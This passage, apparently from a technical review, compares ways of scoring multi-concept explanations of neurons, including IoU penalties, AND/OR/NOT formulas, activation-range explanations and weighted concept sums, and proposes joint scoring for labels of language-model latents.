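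Coverage can't be the only criterion, because adding a label never lowers it. Intersection over union (IoU), computed for the whole set, also penalises false alarms, but a very long list can still score well. For example, a separate, very detailed label for each of the 100 texts would cover them all with no false alarms. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) points out that the best achievable IoU approaches 1 if there is no limit on an explanation's length. Testing on new texts would expose a list of memorised examples, but it wouldn't show that a list of 50 dog breeds is unnecessarily long for a unit that responds to dogs.

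One remedy is to charge a fixed cost c for each of the k labels:

score = IoU − c × k

| Labels | Best and mean precision | Coverage | Redundancy | Score with c = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 70% | 0% | 0.65 |
| A and B | 1 | 90% | 0% | 0.80 |
| Five paraphrases of A | 1 | 70% | 80% | 0.45 |

Adding C to the second set raises its score to 0.85. With a penalty of 0.15 per label, B would still be worth listing but C would not. The penalty therefore determines how large a sense must be to be worth listing, which depends on what readers need the labels for.

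### Formulas with AND, OR and NOT

Researchers who study image models have scored explanations with several parts for years. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) extended Network Dissection, which labels each neuron with the one concept that best overlaps with its strongest activations. The paper used images already marked with the position of every object, part and colour, covering 1,105 concepts in all. A neuron counted as active at a pixel if its activation there was in its top 0.5%.

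The search starts with the single concepts that have the highest IoU. It joins each to another concept with AND, OR or AND NOT, keeps the ten best formulas, and repeats this until the formulas reach a maximum length. The search calculates IoU for the whole formula, so adding a paraphrase of an existing term doesn't raise the score, and adding a term that brings in too many inactive pixels lowers it.

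In the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 that classifies scenes, the mean IoU rose from 0.059 with one concept to 0.099 with ten, and longer formulas added little. Network Dissection labels one neuron "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. A three-term formula reached 0.12, and a ten-term formula reached 0.17 by listing eight kinds of sports ground and excluding football fields and railings.

An IoU this low is easy to raise. Adding a term with OR improves the score whenever the ratio of newly matched active pixels to newly matched inactive ones is higher than the current IoU. At 0.059, a term can add 16 inactive pixels for every active one and still raise the score. A term unrelated to the neuron would add about 200 inactive pixels for every active one, so the longer formulas do carry information, but some of the concepts in them may not reliably activate the neuron.

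Mu and Andreas also inspected 128 neurons and their ten-term formulas by hand. They judged that 40 neurons (31%) responded to at least some unrelated concepts. Another 28 had formulas whose words look unrelated but whose images share a visual pattern. For example, "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" describes a neuron that detects vertical rails, but the data had no concept for vertical rails. Someone who counted senses from the words alone would have called 68 neurons (53%) polysemantic.

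Keeping only the best few formulas at each step can also miss the best one overall. La Rosa and Gilpin developed a search that is guaranteed to find the best formula of up to three concepts. It returned a different formula from the usual search for 9%, 23% and 39% of neurons in three networks. Where the formulas differed, their scores were close (0.077 against 0.073 on average in the ResNet), but the difference in meaning can matter. One formula from the usual search was "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room". No image showed a ball pit in a dining room, so there was no evidence that the exclusion applied to ball pits. The guaranteed search returned a formula that applied the exclusion only to flowers and had exactly the same IoU. Even a good joint score can therefore be consistent with more than one reading of a neuron.

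### Explaining each range of activations

These formulas describe only the strongest activations. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco, 2023) divides each neuron's activations into five ranges by strength and finds a three-concept formula for each range. One neuron responds to windmills, closets and amusement parks at different activation strengths.

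They also measured activation coverage, which is the coverage defined above, counted in pixels and within one range.

| Explanation | IoU | Activation coverage |
|---|---|---|
| One concept, top 0.5% of activations | 0.05 | 0.14 |
| Three-concept formula, top 0.5% | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| Five ranges, average | 0.15 | 0.37 |
| Lowest range only | 0.27 | 0.54 |
| Highest range only | 0.09 | 0.22 |

Using three concepts instead of one hardly changed the coverage of the strongest activations. This is partly because most of the single concepts were whole scenes, which fill the entire image and so overlap with many activations.

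The average for the five ranges looks much better, but most of the improvement comes from the lowest ranges. Their formulas are often lists of colours, such as "black OR blue OR grey". La Rosa and colleagues found the same kind of formula in untrained networks and concluded that the search defaults to it when activations are effectively random. This happened in the lowest range for 93% of the ResNet-18 neurons they examined.

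They compared the formulas across all five ranges and judged about 85% of neurons to be polysemantic. They call this judgement subjective, and it presumably depends on how they treated the lists of colours.

Each formula is tested against its own range and the results are averaged, so these scores don't measure how well the five formulas together predict the neuron. For instance, one image can fit the formulas for several ranges at once. Sorting by strength also can't separate two senses that activate a unit equally.

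### Weighted sums of concepts

Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, predict the whole range with one equation:

predicted activation = w₁P(c₁) + w₂P(c₂) + …

Here P(c₁) is the probability that the image contains concept c₁, and the weight w₁ is how strongly that concept activates the neuron. The probabilities come from existing image labels or from SigLIP, a model that scores how well a text matches an image.

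They had evidence that weaker activations matter. They switched off the neurons of a ResNet-50 one at a time and measured how much the network's accuracy and loss changed on each image. The 0.2% of images that activated a neuron most strongly accounted for only 1.5% of its total effect, and the top 10% accounted for 31%.

Weights can show how strongly a latent activates on each meaning, which a list of labels can't. Suppose the latent that activates at 10 on bread and 4 on chess sees both rarely and equally often. The label "bread" then has a correlation of 0.93 with the activations. The label "bread or chess" covers both meanings but has a correlation of only 0.92, because it predicts the same activation for both. The weighted sum 10 × bread + 4 × chess has a correlation of 1.

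One real neuron of this kind responds most strongly to snow and skiing, and more weakly to dog-like animals. The older methods described only the snow, but the weighted sum includes both.

The method chooses its concepts in two steps. First, a regression that favours few concepts finds promising ones. A search then adds these one at a time, up to ten, and stops when no concept would raise the correlation by more than 0.02 on images set aside for this purpose. This threshold penalises length, so the search leaves out a paraphrase of a concept already in the sum, because it would improve the prediction very little.

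It can also leave out rare senses. Suppose a complete explanation would have a correlation of 1 with a rarely active unit. By the earlier formula, omitting a sense that makes up a share q of equally strong activations lowers the correlation to √(1 − q). The search therefore adds the sense only if q is more than about 4%. If noise limits the complete explanation to a correlation of 0.4, the threshold rises to nearly 10%. Sense C in the opening example would barely qualify, and a sense 50 times rarer than the dominant one would be left out.

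On new images, the weighted sums' predictions correlated about twice as strongly with actual activations as those of the best single labels. In the last layer group of the ResNet-50, the sums using SigLIP's concepts had a mean correlation of 0.377, compared with 0.187 for CLIP-Dissect, a method that picks one concept per neuron. The sums had 4.7 concepts on average. Increasing the number of concepts from exactly four to exactly five raised the correlation slightly, from 0.355 to 0.377.

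A larger SigLIP model scored the new images, which could favour explanations built with SigLIP. When Oikarinen and Weng replaced it with a model from another family, the two correlations fell to 0.296 and 0.173, leaving a smaller but still large lead. The explanations are far from complete, since a correlation of 0.377 accounts for only 14% of the variance.

Here too, the number of concepts can differ from the number of senses. The sum for one ResNet-50 neuron includes several kinds of bird, each prominent at a different strength, but "birds" would summarise most of it.

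### The methods side by side

Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Top Activations*, scored all these kinds of explanation by how well they predict a neuron's activation on every image in a test set. They also included INVERT, which builds formulas from a dataset's class labels. For the range-based method, they combined the five formulas into one prediction by adding the middle values of the ranges whose formulas fit the image. The table gives mean correlations for a ResNet-50 and a vision Transformer.

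| Explanation | Concepts per neuron | ResNet-50 | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network Dissection | 1 | 0.124 | 0.034 |
| AND, OR and NOT formula | 3 | 0.140 | 0.047 |
| Range-based | 5 | 0.099 | 0.053 |
| Range-based | 15 | 0.151 | 0.057 |
| INVERT | 1 | 0.187 | 0.134 |
| INVERT | 3 | 0.234 | 0.110 |
| Weighted sum, SigLIP | 1 | 0.241 | 0.297 |
| Weighted sum, SigLIP | 4.7 (ResNet), 1.8 (Transformer) | 0.377 | 0.349 |

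More concepts usually help, but less than one might expect. Fifteen concepts in five ranges predict the ResNet neurons only slightly better than a three-concept formula, and one well-chosen concept does better than both. In the Transformer, INVERT's three-concept formulas do worse than its single concepts. A method's objective seems to matter more than the length of its descriptions. The first four rows come from methods that look for overlap with a range of activations, while the weighted sums are fitted to the activations themselves, which gives them an advantage when the score is a correlation. The formulas and ranges are also at a disadvantage in the Transformer, because they need activations with a position in the image, which these neurons lack.

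The researchers then showed workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk a concept and 15 images and asked them to tick the images that contained the concept. Rating all 50,000 images for one label would have cost about $600, so the researchers chose 180 images per label, favouring those likely to be informative according to SigLIP, and corrected the estimate for this selection. Three people rated each image. Raters were wrong about 23% of the time, so the researchers combined their answers statistically, in one version with SigLIP's prediction as a starting point. The whole study covered 100 neurons in each network and cost $2,160.

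Using SigLIP, the labels from the weighted-sum method had a mean correlation of 0.21, compared with 0.15 for CLIP-Dissect, 0.13 for INVERT and 0.11 for MAIA. But SigLIP had also been used to choose the weighted-sum labels. With a neutral starting point instead, the top two methods scored 0.11 and 0.10, a difference that was not statistically significant in either network.

The human study used only single-concept labels. It supports the view that a label should describe the full range of activations, but it doesn't show how people would rate a weighted sum of five concepts, or whether adding concepts improves the human score as it improves the automatic one. People would have to rate each concept separately, so at the study's price of $2.16 per label, testing five concepts would cost about $11 per neuron.

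### Readability and completeness

The ten-term formula for sports grounds predicts the neuron's activations better than "bullring", but most readers would rather have "sports fields, except football fields". The formula is long largely because its fixed vocabulary lacks the right word. A language model could shorten such a list, but someone would need to score the shorter version, because "sports fields" might also include grounds that don't activate the neuron.

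When the senses really are unrelated, a label has to be either long or incomplete. Most work on formulas uses no more than three concepts. Oikarinen and Weng object that the range-based method produces 15 concepts that "interact in complicated ways", and argue that a weighted sum can be about as complete and much simpler. The table above supports them on accuracy. They are probably right about simplicity too, but none of these studies measured how well readers could use explanations of different lengths.

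Listing the labels in order of the coverage each adds would avoid some of the conflict. The opening example would read "A (70%), B (20%), C (10%)". A reader in a hurry could stop after A and still know that it leaves out 30% of the activations. A label that only paraphrases an earlier one would add 0% and could be dropped. If the senses differ in strength, the typical activation for each could appear beside its share.

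### Applying this to language models

Joint scoring is possible for text. Mu and Andreas also explained neurons in a small model that reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second. Their concepts were the 2,000 most common words, parts of speech, and how many words the sentences shared. One neuron is active mainly when the first sentence contains "man" and the second doesn't. Unlike in the image model, the scores were still rising when formulas grew beyond 30 terms. This is probably because the vocabulary consists of single words, and one meaning can take many of them. For example, a five-term formula for another neuron lists "sitting" and "sits" separately.

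Modern explainers can write labels for meanings instead of words, but most procedures for scoring latents still start from a single-sentence explanation of each, as Paulo and Belrose (2026) note in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*. PRISM and NeuronScope already produce several labels per unit, so the missing part is a joint score for those labels.

A scorer could judge each label separately on the same texts. A program could then combine the answers, either by counting a text as a match if any label fits or by fitting weights. This would avoid giving the scorer one long, complicated label, which may have been the problem with the human label for "so far", "thus far" and "to date". Separate answers also make it easy to calculate coverage, redundancy and each label's contribution.

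Scoring errors would add up, however. If the scorer wrongly accepts 5% of unrelated texts for each label, a set of five labels will match about 23% of them. In a test with equal numbers of active and inactive texts, adding a correct label for a sense that makes up only 2% of activations would then lower balanced accuracy. Checking each match with a second, stricter model would reduce this problem.

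Choosing the texts is harder, because a test with equal numbers of active and inactive texts hides most of the false alarms that a label would cause in ordinary text. A reliable estimate would need either thousands of inactive texts or a selection method like the one in *Beyond Top Activations*, with SigLIP replaced by a text-matching model that takes little compute and finds the inactive texts most likely to fit a label. The program would then weight each text by how common its kind is, so the estimate wouldn't depend on the test resembling ordinary text.

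Long lists of labels also score higher through chance matches, so the final score should come from fresh texts and be compared with the score of an equally long set of labels written for other units.

Before applying the score to real units, researchers could test it on artificial units with a known mix of meanings, such as 70% bread, 20% chess and 10% Portuguese place names. If the score is sound, the pair "bread" and "chess" should score higher than "bread" alone, and five paraphrases of "bread" should score lower than either. The full set of three should score highest, unless the penalty per label is large enough to exclude a meaning that makes up a tenth of the activations.
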